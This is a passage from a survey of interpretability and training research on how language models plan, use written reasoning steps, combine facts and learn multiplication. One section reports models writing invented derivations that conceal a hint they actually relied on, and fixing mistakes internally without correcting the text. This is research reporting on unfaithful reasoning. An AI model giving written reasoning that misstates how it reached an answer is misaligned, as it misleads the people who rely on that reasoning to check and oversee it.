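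The line break is a stricter test because it has no sound of its own. The studies largely agree on this test, since Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. The other models can rhyme by attending back to the first line. A readable rhyme at the line break is therefore weak evidence of planning, just as a readable bridge entity is weak evidence of a second hop.

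The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement about backward planning, because two of the studies that measured it used Qwen3. But they measured it differently. Maar and colleagues compare the rhyming rate with chance and remove only one word, so a phrase such as "the day and the night" is enough to raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen test whether the steered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line does. They keep steering in both cases, which might hide a small difference.

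Steering strength also matters, but the multipliers 1.5 and 7 aren't comparable because one applies to an average difference across the whole activation and the other to selected features. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic rule misses many rhyme features, so their intervention may leave part of the original rhyme in place and understate how much the model plans. An intervention that is too strong can also insert a word without changing any plan.

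*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows that inserting a word can give misleading results. In tests on open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found no evidence of planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." These results show that small models can rhyme without storing a plan at the line break, but they don't contradict the findings on Claude.

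### Plans or breadcrumbs

A model may represent information that is useful for a later word without having learned to prepare for that word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for why a model represents such information. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information that doesn't help predict the next token but helps with later ones. In the *breadcrumbs* explanation, the information that helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones.

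The difference lies in the training signal. The loss is a sum over positions, so its gradient contains a term for the effect of the computation at each position i on the loss at each position j:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂(loss at j) / ∂(weights used at i), for j ≥ i

Only the terms with j > i reward preparation. *Myopic training* removes them, and the resulting increase in loss measures how much the model benefits from pre-caching.

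Wu and colleagues first confirmed that transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, the model occasionally had to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous inputs, which is much easier if it has already computed each value. Even when such sums were required only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the values were never needed, the model learned to compute them in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

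Ordinary text gave a different result. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap in loss between myopic and normal training grew with model size in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

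Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that myopic training caused a much larger increase in loss, from 2.53 to 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories. Their version of myopic training is stricter because it also prevents later errors from updating the weights that determine what earlier tokens pass on. This may explain part of the difference.

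A third possible explanation for features that don't help predict the next token is *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position may also appear at others where it has no use. The presence of such features is therefore not proof of pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues also removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. The features that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead tended to have relatively less effect on later predictions. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, but they tested average text, which may offer little to plan for. On such text, Ma and Rui's probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes did far better on couplets, where the rhyme comes about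 eight tokens after the line break. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models computed little beyond the next few tokens on text generated from a grammar, but computed further ahead in path-finding.

Steering and patching alone can't distinguish these explanations, because later positions can use a breadcrumb just as they use a pre-cached result. A more informative test is to remove the representation and check whether this affects the next token's prediction. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude's line still began with "His hunger was" and changed only afterward. This counts against breadcrumbs, though the suppression may have changed the probability of "His" without changing the model's choice. A direct test of pre-caching would be to train a myopic model on couplets and see whether a representation of the planned rhyme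 still appears at the line break.

The "accountant" features help predict the next token, "an", so they can form without pre-caching, but they still satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. Breadcrumbs and planning are therefore compatible, because pre-caching and breadcrumbs explain why a representation forms, while forward and backward planning describe what it does.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan backward. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the model has to predict "accountant", so the mistake affects only one prediction. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistake, which may create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but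 their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

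## What written reasoning steps change inside a model

A model that writes "John Lennon" before it looks up his spouse can use every layer for the second lookup, because the name goes back in at the bottom of the stack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can run up to

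L × (T + 1)

layers in sequence. For a 32-layer model, ten written tokens raise the ceiling from 32 to 352.

The extra depth comes from the length of the text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models trained to write long chains of thought use about as many layers per token as their base models.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

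A transformer's number of layers is fixed, while its input can keep growing. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this rules out. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Under standard assumptions, this class leaves out some simple sequential tasks. One is running an arbitrary *finite automaton*, a machine that reads its input one item at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Another is deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph. What written steps add depends on how their number grows with the input length n:

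| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not paths in directed graphs |
| About n | Any finite automaton |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a somewhat idealized transformer. The limits also concern inputs that grow indefinitely, so a deep model may do well at the lengths that occur in practice. The path-finding models, for example, joined stretches of a chain, so the number of steps they could follow grew exponentially with the number of layers.

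Li and colleagues show by construction that a fixed-depth transformer can carry out any calculation made up of T logic operations by writing T tokens, one for the result of each operation. To compute "x₂ and not x₁", it first writes the value of "not x₁". Attention then fetches that value and x₂, and a feed-forward layer combines them. The construction stores the list of operations in the vectors that mark token positions. Whoever sets the weights must therefore already know the procedure, and training may not find such weights.

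Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a series of permutations of five items. Even models with few layers learned the task when they used written steps, while accuracy without them was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. Written steps also provide more labels to learn from, so the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back in. These models did not learn the task well, so the extra labels alone don't explain the benefit.

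Results on ordinary benchmarks fit the theory. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sprague and colleagues of 20 benchmarks, in which chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks it helped much less, and sometimes made results worse.

### How a model finds its place in its own text

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) identified the attention pattern that a small model uses to continue a written calculation. Their transformers had two layers with one head each. In the parity task, the model reads a series of 0s and 1s and writes a state for each digit, which is 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd.

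Take the input 1, 0, 1, 1, with the digits at positions 1 to 4 and a mark for the end of the input at position 5. The correct states are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the model writes them as follows:

| Current token | First head reads | Digit needed | Second head reads | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End mark, position 5 (counts as 0) | End mark | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1st | 1 | 0 + 1 → 1 |
| State 1, position 6 | End mark | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2nd | 0 | 1 + 0 → 1 |
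| State 1, position 7 | End mark | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3rd | 1 | 1 + 1 → 0 |
| State 0, position 8 | End mark | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4th | 1 | 0 + 1 → 1 |

The first head locates the end of the input. The model uses that position and the current one to calculate which digit comes next, and the second head copies that digit. The previous state is already available as the token at the current position. The last feed-forward layer then combines the state with the digit. Cabannes and colleagues call this pair of attention steps an *iteration head*.

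Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers blocked all other attention, but fell almost to chance when they stopped either head from attending to its target. They also took a model that had learned to copy its input and retrained only its last feed-forward layer on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, which suggests that the heads retrieve the information needed at each step and this layer contains the rule for the task.

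Heads learned on one rule can also be reused for another. A model that trained for 200 epochs on replacing the state s with s·x + 1 modulo 11, where x is the next input, and then switched to parity needed fewer than 300 epochs in total, compared with about 1,000 for training on parity alone. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn because it has many solutions, which pull the weights in different directions.

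One of those solutions adds up all the digits in parallel and checks whether the total is even. In some small models, this worked better than writing the steps. Parity therefore illustrates the mechanism well even though the task doesn't require it. Pan and colleagues list parity among the problems that a fixed-depth transformer can't solve, but that is true only if the model's numerical precision stays constant as the input grows.

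### Neurons for the current state

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with 60 states, compared with two for parity. Each state is one way of rearranging five items with an even number of swaps. Each input is a move that changes the state, and a GPT-2-style model writes the new state after every move. To do this, it needs only the last state and the next move. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs of state and move, and 60 of them lead to each new state.

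Activation patching showed that feed-forward layers do most of this work. The last one accounts for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Its neurons tend to respond to pairs that lead to one particular state, and the researchers could assign 90% of them to a state on this basis. They then compared the sets of active neurons, A and B, for two prompts:

overlap = (neurons in both A and B) / (neurons in A or B)

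The overlap was close to 1 when the prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they didn't. The model therefore treats different histories as equivalent if they end in the same state, as a finite automaton does.

The model also relies on the last state it has written. False states earlier in the text hardly affected the next state, but a false last state reduced accuracy to 1.7%. A working automaton should fail in this way, because a move never takes two different states to the same result, so applying the right move to the wrong state always gives a wrong answer.

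A model that is accurate on single steps can still fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. After training on sequences of up to 20 moves, a version of the model got 99% of 20-move sequences right, 24% of 24-move sequences and none of the 30-move sequences. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, made no errors at any of these lengths.

### Training on the bridge entity

In the grokking experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model had to give the tail of a two-hop fact without writing the bridge. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, used the same kind of data but trained the model to write the bridge and then the tail. Their model was nearly perfect on unseen combinations of ordinary facts after about 4,000 training steps, compared with roughly 700,000 in the original experiment. It also learned to combine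 isolated facts, which the original model never did. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of two-hop failures, report nearly 100% accuracy on isolated facts with this method, but note that it requires a label for every bridge entity.

The trained model has a two-stage circuit. Given "Imagine, performer, spouse", it first finds John Lennon at the last position and writes the name. It finds this intermediate answer by layer 3 for ordinary facts and by layer 5 for isolated ones. In the second stage, it uses only "spouse" and "John Lennon".

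Yao, Ren and colleagues suggest that finding the bridge early leaves more layers for the second lookup. But that lookup starts again from the first layer once the model has written the name, so it has the whole stack either way. A more likely reason for the success with isolated facts is that the second lookup can now use the lower layers, where the model stores them. The paper also describes the training as internalizing the reasoning steps. This is misleading, since the second stage needs the written name as its input. (Other methods remove the written steps during training so that the model has to do without them.)

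The model was largely unaffected when fewer than 20% of the training examples had a wrong final entity in their written steps. Errors in both the bridge and the final entity did much more damage, even at rates of 5% and 10%.

Training on two-hop questions did not teach the model to answer three-hop questions. It did well when the researchers split each three-hop question into two overlapping two-hop questions, so it had the necessary facts but had not learned to continue to a third hop. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a theory that helps explain this. In this theory, written steps help with unfamiliar problems because the model applies one learned predictor repeatedly, each time to a familiar kind of input. If the model has only seen prompts with one or two relations, a prompt with three is unfamiliar from the first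 step.

### Whether the text or the extra computation helps

Writing out steps also gives a model more token positions to compute with, which might help regardless of what the text says. Researchers can test this by replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots. The results seem to conflict. Li and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a model prompted to write dots did no better than one that answered directly, but Pan and colleagues describe later work by Pfau and colleagues (2024) in which models solved complex problems with dots in place of the steps. Pan and colleagues also report that Goyal and colleagues (2024) improved performance on tasks from question answering to mathematics with a trained "pause" token.

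Fixed filler tokens such as dots, like the numbers in Greenblatt's tests, only add room for parallel computation. Later positions can read the vectors computed at a dot, but only in higher layers, so a chain of dependent steps still can't be longer than the model's number of layers. Pan and colleagues infer that extra tokens add depth and that their meaning may be secondary, but the claim about depth is wrong for fixed filler.

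The state-tracking study compared pause tokens with written states. With pause tokens, accuracy held up for somewhat longer sequences than in a standard transformer but then collapsed. With written states, the model learned sequences 100 times as long as its number of layers. So for long chains of dependent steps, the benefit comes from the content of the text.

### When written steps do not show how the model got its answer

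A model can write out its steps while also computing the answer another way. According to Pan and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found this in Llama 2 on multi-step questions about how categories are related. Some components followed the written steps while others worked on the answer directly from the question, and the two routes came together in later layers. A written chain can therefore be correct without determining the answer.

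Pan and colleagues also summarize behavioral evidence from 2025. When Chen and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint, models often invented a derivation that led to it without mentioning the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes made a mistake in a written step and corrected it internally but not in the text.

A model that can perform several dependent steps without writing them out, as GPT-6 Astra can, may already have the answer before it starts writing. The text is better evidence of how the model reached its answer when a problem requires more dependent steps than the layers can perform in one pass, because some intermediate results then have to go through the text. Even then, a particular sentence may play no part in the calculation.

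Some useful kinds of training weaken the link between a model's written steps and its computation. When Zhang, Du and colleagues included false last states in the training data, accuracy after such an error rose from 1.7% to 89.6%. A probe could still read the true previous state in the layers before the last, so the model probably recovered it from earlier activations instead of relying on the text. In another experiment, the training text skipped states at random. Probes then found the next three states in the vector at a single position, so the model had computed further ahead than it had written. Training a model to tolerate errors or write less may therefore make its steps harder to check.

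A researcher can test whether a written step matters by changing it and checking whether the answer changes, much as activation patching does with a vector. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, corrected it or reached the answer by a second route, and researchers can distinguish these cases only by testing the activations. Penalizing inconsistent explanations during training does not reliably make them faithful. Pan and colleagues cite work by Tanneru and colleagues (2024) in which, on complex tasks, models trained this way still gave plausible explanations that did not reflect what had caused their answers.

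## Better training data and added training targets

Multi-digit multiplication is the clearest case of researchers finding what a failing network lacked and then changing the training to supply it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers. A model that saw only problems and answers got 81% of the individual digits right, but it got all eight digits right in only about 1% of the products. A 12-layer model did no better. A third model, again with two layers, trained on the same 80,800 problems with written steps, which the researchers gradually removed. It got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

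### Removing written steps during training

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this form of *implicit chain-of-thought training* as a simpler alternative to an earlier version. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then delete a few tokens at a time from the start of the written steps and continue training, so the model has to do a little more of the work internally at each stage.

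Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can destabilize training. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimizer, because its running averages come from the old task. They also occasionally deleted more tokens than scheduled to prepare the model for the next stage. The model did worse on seven-digit multiplication when they left out either measure or deleted tokens twice as fast.

With this method, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, 11 times faster than when it wrote out the steps. With 11-digit numbers, it couldn't do without the steps entirely. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method helped less:

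| Model | Trained without steps | Steps removed in training | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Researchers have tested the method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with uneven gains. The method was not based on an analysis of a network's internals. Bai and colleagues did that analysis later, and only for multiplication.

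Other results from Deng and colleagues show that the 1% in the newer study is not a general limit. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer pretrained model, reached 29% on four-digit multiplication without written steps after training on ten times as many problems. A model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes a version of the method for parity. The intermediate results form a tree, and training removes them in growing batches that follow the tree's levels. With eight relevant bits, there are seven results but only three stages. Zeros replace the removed steps, so the text keeps its length and the model can still compute in the extra positions, as it could with filler tokens.

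### What the failing model lacked

In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on a running sum. Let a₀ and b₀ be the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on. The running sum for column k is

sum(k) = Σ aᵢbⱼ (for all i + j = k) + carry(k − 1)

The last digit of this sum goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 47 × 36:

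| Column | Products | Running sum | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 | 45 + 4 = 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1692. With four-digit numbers, the thousands column adds up four products, and the carry into it depends on six others. Bai and colleagues had their models write the answer from the ones digit upward. The model without steps soon learned the first two digits and the last, and later the third, but never the four in between.

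The researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured how the scores of the output digits moved. In the successful model, the scores of the middle digits moved with every input digit that determines them, but in the failing model some of those input digits had no effect. Linear probes also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model.

Its attention patterns suggest how it collects the products. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about that pair at an earlier position. When the model writes the hundreds digit, for example, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs for a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The written steps it learned from instead multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time, so the model apparently did not just compress those steps.

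In the successful model's final layer, the representations of the even digits form one pentagon and those of the odd digits form another, parallel to it. Waves of a few frequencies describe this arrangement, much as they describe the circles in the network that learned modular addition. The failing model shows no obvious pattern of this kind.

This account relies on probes, attention patterns and changes to the input. The researchers did not replace the stored products inside the network to see whether the answer would change.

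### Predicting the running sum

Their best test of the diagnosis was to train another two-layer model without written steps but with an added target. They attached a linear readout to each of two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running sum at every answer position:

total loss = usual loss + λ × average of (predicted sum − true sum)²

Here λ sets the weight of the added target. This model reached 99% accuracy, learning the outer digits first and then the inner ones. Its attention pattern resembled that of the model trained with disappearing steps, though one head attended to all the relevant digits at once. Two layers are therefore enough to represent a solution, but the original training failed to find one.

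Added targets were not enough, however, for the small transformers that Li and colleagues trained to combine permutations. The difference may be that a network can compute the products for a column in parallel, while combining permutations in general takes more sequential steps than a few layers can perform.

Bai and colleagues chose this target because they had found a readable running sum in the successful model but not in the failing one. But a researcher who knows long multiplication could have chosen the same target without examining either network. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to their task, and they demonstrated it only in a two-layer model. Most questions that people ask a language model have no known formula for the right intermediate value.

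*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single line. When the digit products are in a grid, each step depends only on its neighbors, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is a good reason not to treat multiplication as a measure of what transformers can do in general. However, the grid and the matching architecture already provide much of the multiplication method, which a language model has to learn from text.

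### Adding combined facts to real data

The small-transformer experiments suggested that raising the ratio of inferred to atomic facts would help with factual questions, but this is difficult with real data. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) estimates that in a large, randomly linked set of facts, the two-hop ratio cannot exceed the average number of facts per entity. The artificial data of Wang and colleagues had 20 facts per entity, allowing ratios up to 20. With two facts per entity, the limit would be about 2, below the lowest ratio known to produce slow generalization, 3.6.

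Abramov and colleagues started from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, where the ratio was about 0.5. They used a language model to generate more facts and questions. For comparisons, such as whether two landmarks are in the same country, they expanded 120 atomic and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000. For composition, which chains facts as in the spouse question, they expanded 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000. They then trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. These are its results when the facts were short triples:

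| Question type | Ratio after expansion | New combinations of practiced facts | Facts never combined in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 8 | 100% | 96% |
| Composition | 6.25 | 93% | 7% |

Without the added data, the last column would be 59% and 3%. A same-country question has only two possible answers, so 59% is not far above guessing. The figures come from the best of three training runs, though according to the paper, runs differed by only one or two percentage points.

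The result is a success only on comparison questions, although the paper presents it as a success on real-world multi-hop reasoning. The same pattern appeared in the artificial experiments, where networks could compare isolated facts but could not use them as second hops. Raising the ratio does not change this if no training question uses those facts as second hops. Learning was slower with full Wikipedia paragraphs than with triples, and the gains on unfamiliar comparisons were modest.

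Earlier work on circuits led to this method by identifying the ratio as important. But the test is small. The model is no larger than those in the artificial experiments, and the language model generated most of the training facts.

Some of those facts were false. Abramov and colleagues report that false facts can help, presumably because the network learns how facts combine whether or not they are true. They warn that false facts might overwrite true ones, which would be unacceptable in medicine or law, and leave measuring the loss of factual accuracy to future work. One wrong location may also produce several wrong answers, because each comparison uses two facts, so with 8,000 questions and 1,000 facts, the average fact appears in 16 questions. Facts about invented entities would avoid contradicting true ones, but the paper doesn't test whether they work as well.

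### Linking an entity's two roles

A smaller addition to the data targets the second hop directly. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "John Lennon" with the answer "John Lennon". On artificial data, this let models answer two-hop questions they otherwise failed.

Identity examples connect the model's representation of an entity as an answer with its representation of the same entity as an input. Zhang and colleagues found in their 2026 study of two-hop failures that these two representations were almost unrelated in an ordinary transformer. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training with identity examples aligns the two representations. It also proves that without these examples, the representations stay nearly perpendicular and the model cannot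 perform two-hop reasoning.

That requirement doesn't apply to transformers in general. Venuto and Venuto obtained the same ability by repeating facts behind a placeholder, and Zhang and colleagues improved it by training the upper layers separately. The separate training followed directly from a diagnosis of the network, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it adds a training stage and more computation. Using identity examples takes much less computation.

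However, identity examples can improve accuracy without creating a two-step mechanism. The identity-bridge paper also proves that they can work in a single-layer model, which has no room for a second lookup that depends on the first. In that model, the examples lead training to associate the first entity with the last.

### Teaching short chains first

Yao and colleagues measured how many training questions a transformer needs to learn longer chains. On their larger dataset, which had 500 entities with 20 relations each, a 12-layer GPT-2-style model learned two-hop questions from 20,000 examples, three-hop questions from 200,000 and four-hop questions from 2 million. With half as many examples, its accuracy on three-hop and four-hop questions was below 7%.

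With 250 entities and 10 relations, the model needed 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 examples for the three chain lengths. Three lengths are limited evidence of exponential growth, but the researchers also found a cause. Each extra hop multiplies the number of possible relation sequences by 20 in the larger dataset. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, so the main problem was the number of combinations, more than the length of the chain.

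A *curriculum*, which presents easier questions before harder ones, reduced the amount of training data needed. Training began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. The model needed 232,000 examples (100,000 four-hop and 132,000 shorter) instead of 2 million. Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start hardly helped, even with the same number of training steps, so the order mattered more than the extra data. The amount of data needed still grew with the number of hops.

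Activation patching later explained why the curriculum helped. Under the curriculum, the layers that find the first bridge entity learned to do so in an early stage, and later stages added further lookups. When the model trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three entities appeared together, after about 17,000 steps. These results agree with the account of why curricula work, but curricula are much older than this research, and nobody designed this one from an analysis of a circuit.

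The growth in required data also appeared in a pretrained GPT-2 and, on the smaller dataset, in models with up to 770 million parameters. Yao and colleagues tested the curriculum only on the smallest GPT-2 architecture. Applying it to ordinary text would require knowing how many hops each passage involves, which is easy only for generated questions.

### Starting weights and weight decay

Training settings can also favor combining over memorizing without any change to the data. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer a number and two symbols, each standing for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 or subtracting 8. Given 23 and the symbols for +5 and +1, it had to produce 29. Training included 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols and left out −2 with −8 in both orders.

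They drew the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of

1 / d^γ

where d is the number of inputs to a layer. A higher γ gives smaller weights. If d is 768, for example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes them about seven times smaller. At γ = 0.2, the model did poorly even on new examples of familiar pairs. At 0.5 it handled those but not the missing pairs, and at 0.8 it handled both. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect.

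To see what had changed, the researchers hid the second symbol from the network. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 30 + 1 and 26 + 5, then gave similar outputs in the models that could handle new pairs, but usually not in the others. The successful models also had simpler weights, with many neurons responding to the same few directions. This analysis explains the effect of the settings, but the idea of varying them came from earlier work on how networks simplify during training.

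The effect also appeared on SCAN and COGS, two tests of how well models handle new combinations in language. In a larger test, GPT-2 Medium models trained on 40 billion tokens of code, or of code and Wikipedia, predicted text better when their starting weights were smaller. This extends the text-prediction finding to a realistic dataset but does not show that the larger model reasoned in more steps.

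Ali (2026) found in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* that smaller starting weights are not always better. In a related task with a two-layer model, all 12 runs with moderate starting weights reached at least 84% on new pairs, while only 8 of 12 runs with weights about half that size exceeded 50%. Ali theorizes that the general solution grows more slowly when the starting weights are small, so training may end before it forms.

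The timing of weight decay mattered as well. Each of these runs lasted 20,000 steps, and all the schedules with weight decay applied the same total amount:

| Weight decay applied | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Never | 15% |
| Steps 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| Throughout | 91% |

Ali describes a narrow critical window for applying weight decay, but only the earliest period failed completely. Moving that period 400 steps later raised accuracy to 93%, which Ali takes as evidence of a sharp boundary near the start of training. But weight decay then also ended 400 steps later, so the experiment doesn't show whether the later start or the later end made the difference. The effect did not appear with modular arithmetic or SCAN. The results are a reason to test weight decay schedules on larger models, but they don't yet show how to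 train those models.

### Tracing a component to its training data

A more general approach is to choose a component, find the training samples that build it, and add more of them to the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the score of "B". The researchers also studied heads that attend to the previous token.

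They estimated how much each training sample z contributes to a head with an *influence function*:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here f measures how well the head does its job on test inputs, and ∇f gives the changes to the head's weights that would affect f most. ∇L(z) describes how training on z changes the same weights. The matrix H accounts for the curvature of the loss. It is too large to invert exactly, so the researchers approximated it.

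To check the estimates, they retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads normally form. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating high-influence samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. When the heads formed sooner or later, the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text changed in the same direction.

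Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings of gibberish that a developer might well filter out. These samples occurred evenly throughout training. They were not essential, since induction heads still began to develop when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in a stretch of training. The models also ended up with similar head scores whichever samples the researchers removed or duplicated, so these changes mainly affected when the heads developed.

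Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction-head scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the measured period in all four model sizes. The patterns came from the smallest model, yet they worked better for the largest model than its own patterns did. A developer might therefore use a small model to choose training data for a larger one. General text prediction and factual recall did not get measurably worse.

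Knowledge of internals led directly to this method, which requires first identifying the component and a way to measure it. The evidence is much weaker for models with more than 160 million parameters. The researchers only inspected the most influential samples for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and did not retrain them.

*Patterning* (2026) treats the general problem as the reverse of interpretability, where the goal is to find training data that produce a desired way of generalizing. Its method estimates how the model's internal structure responds to changes in the data, then adjusts the data before or during training. One such adjustment makes an unwanted solution more complex, so that training favors the desired one.

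No one has yet shown that either approach can build a long chain of reasoning. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but Chen and colleagues calculate influence on one head at a time and leave out effects that reach it through other components. So data that strengthen each lookup in a two-hop question separately may not teach the model to connect the two lookups.

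## Architectures that reuse layers

A standard transformer that has stored a fact only in its lower layers can't look it up for a second hop, because the computation has already passed those layers by the time the first hop is done. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so the layers that find John Lennon in one loop can look up his spouse in the next.

In the simplest design, the output of each loop is the input of the next:

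h(r + 1) = f(h(r))

Here h(r) is the set of vectors at all token positions after r loops, and f is a stack of L layers. After R loops, the vectors have passed through

D = L × R

layers. This number is the model's *effective depth*. Four layers that run eight times have an effective depth of 32 but only four layers' worth of parameters. Some models loop only their middle layers. In that case, as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) explains, the effective depth is R times the number of looped layers plus the number of other layers.

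### Combining facts that training never combined

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea with the same kind of two-hop data as Wang and colleagues, including isolated facts that training never combines with others. They trained a four-layer model with one, two, four or eight loops. With one loop, which makes it an ordinary transformer, the model never learned to combine isolated facts. With two loops it learned to in about 7,000 epochs, and with four loops in about 2,000. Four loops also took less wall-clock time, even though each epoch required more computation.

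Greater depth doesn't explain this. An ordinary eight-layer transformer has the same effective depth as four layers run twice, but it failed no matter how long it was trained.

The looped models went through three stages. They memorized the training examples, then learned to combine ordinary facts in new ways, and learned to combine isolated facts only after their accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts was nearly perfect. Ye and colleagues also saw a third stage in ordinary transformers, but those models learned to use isolated facts only as first hops, while the looped models could use them for both hops.

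The logit lens showed the bridge entity poorly in the first stage and clearly in the second. Kohli and colleagues also corrupted the first hop of a question and restored the original activation at the position of the first relation. In the looped model, restoring it at any layer of the first loop helped recover the answer, so the model used what it had computed there.

In their patching results for the ordinary transformer, the bridge entity became readable on isolated facts only from layer 7 of 8, whereas Wang and colleagues found it in place after layer 5. The model may therefore complete the first hop late as well as being unable to do the second, and looping helps with both problems.

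### From four hops to more than twenty

To test longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used 200 entities, 10 relations and 15,000 training questions of each length. They started with short chains and added a new length only when the model reached 95% on unseen questions of the previous length. Models trained with more loops generally learned longer chains, reaching 13 hops with six loops and 16 hops with eight. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did worse than looped models of the same effective depth.

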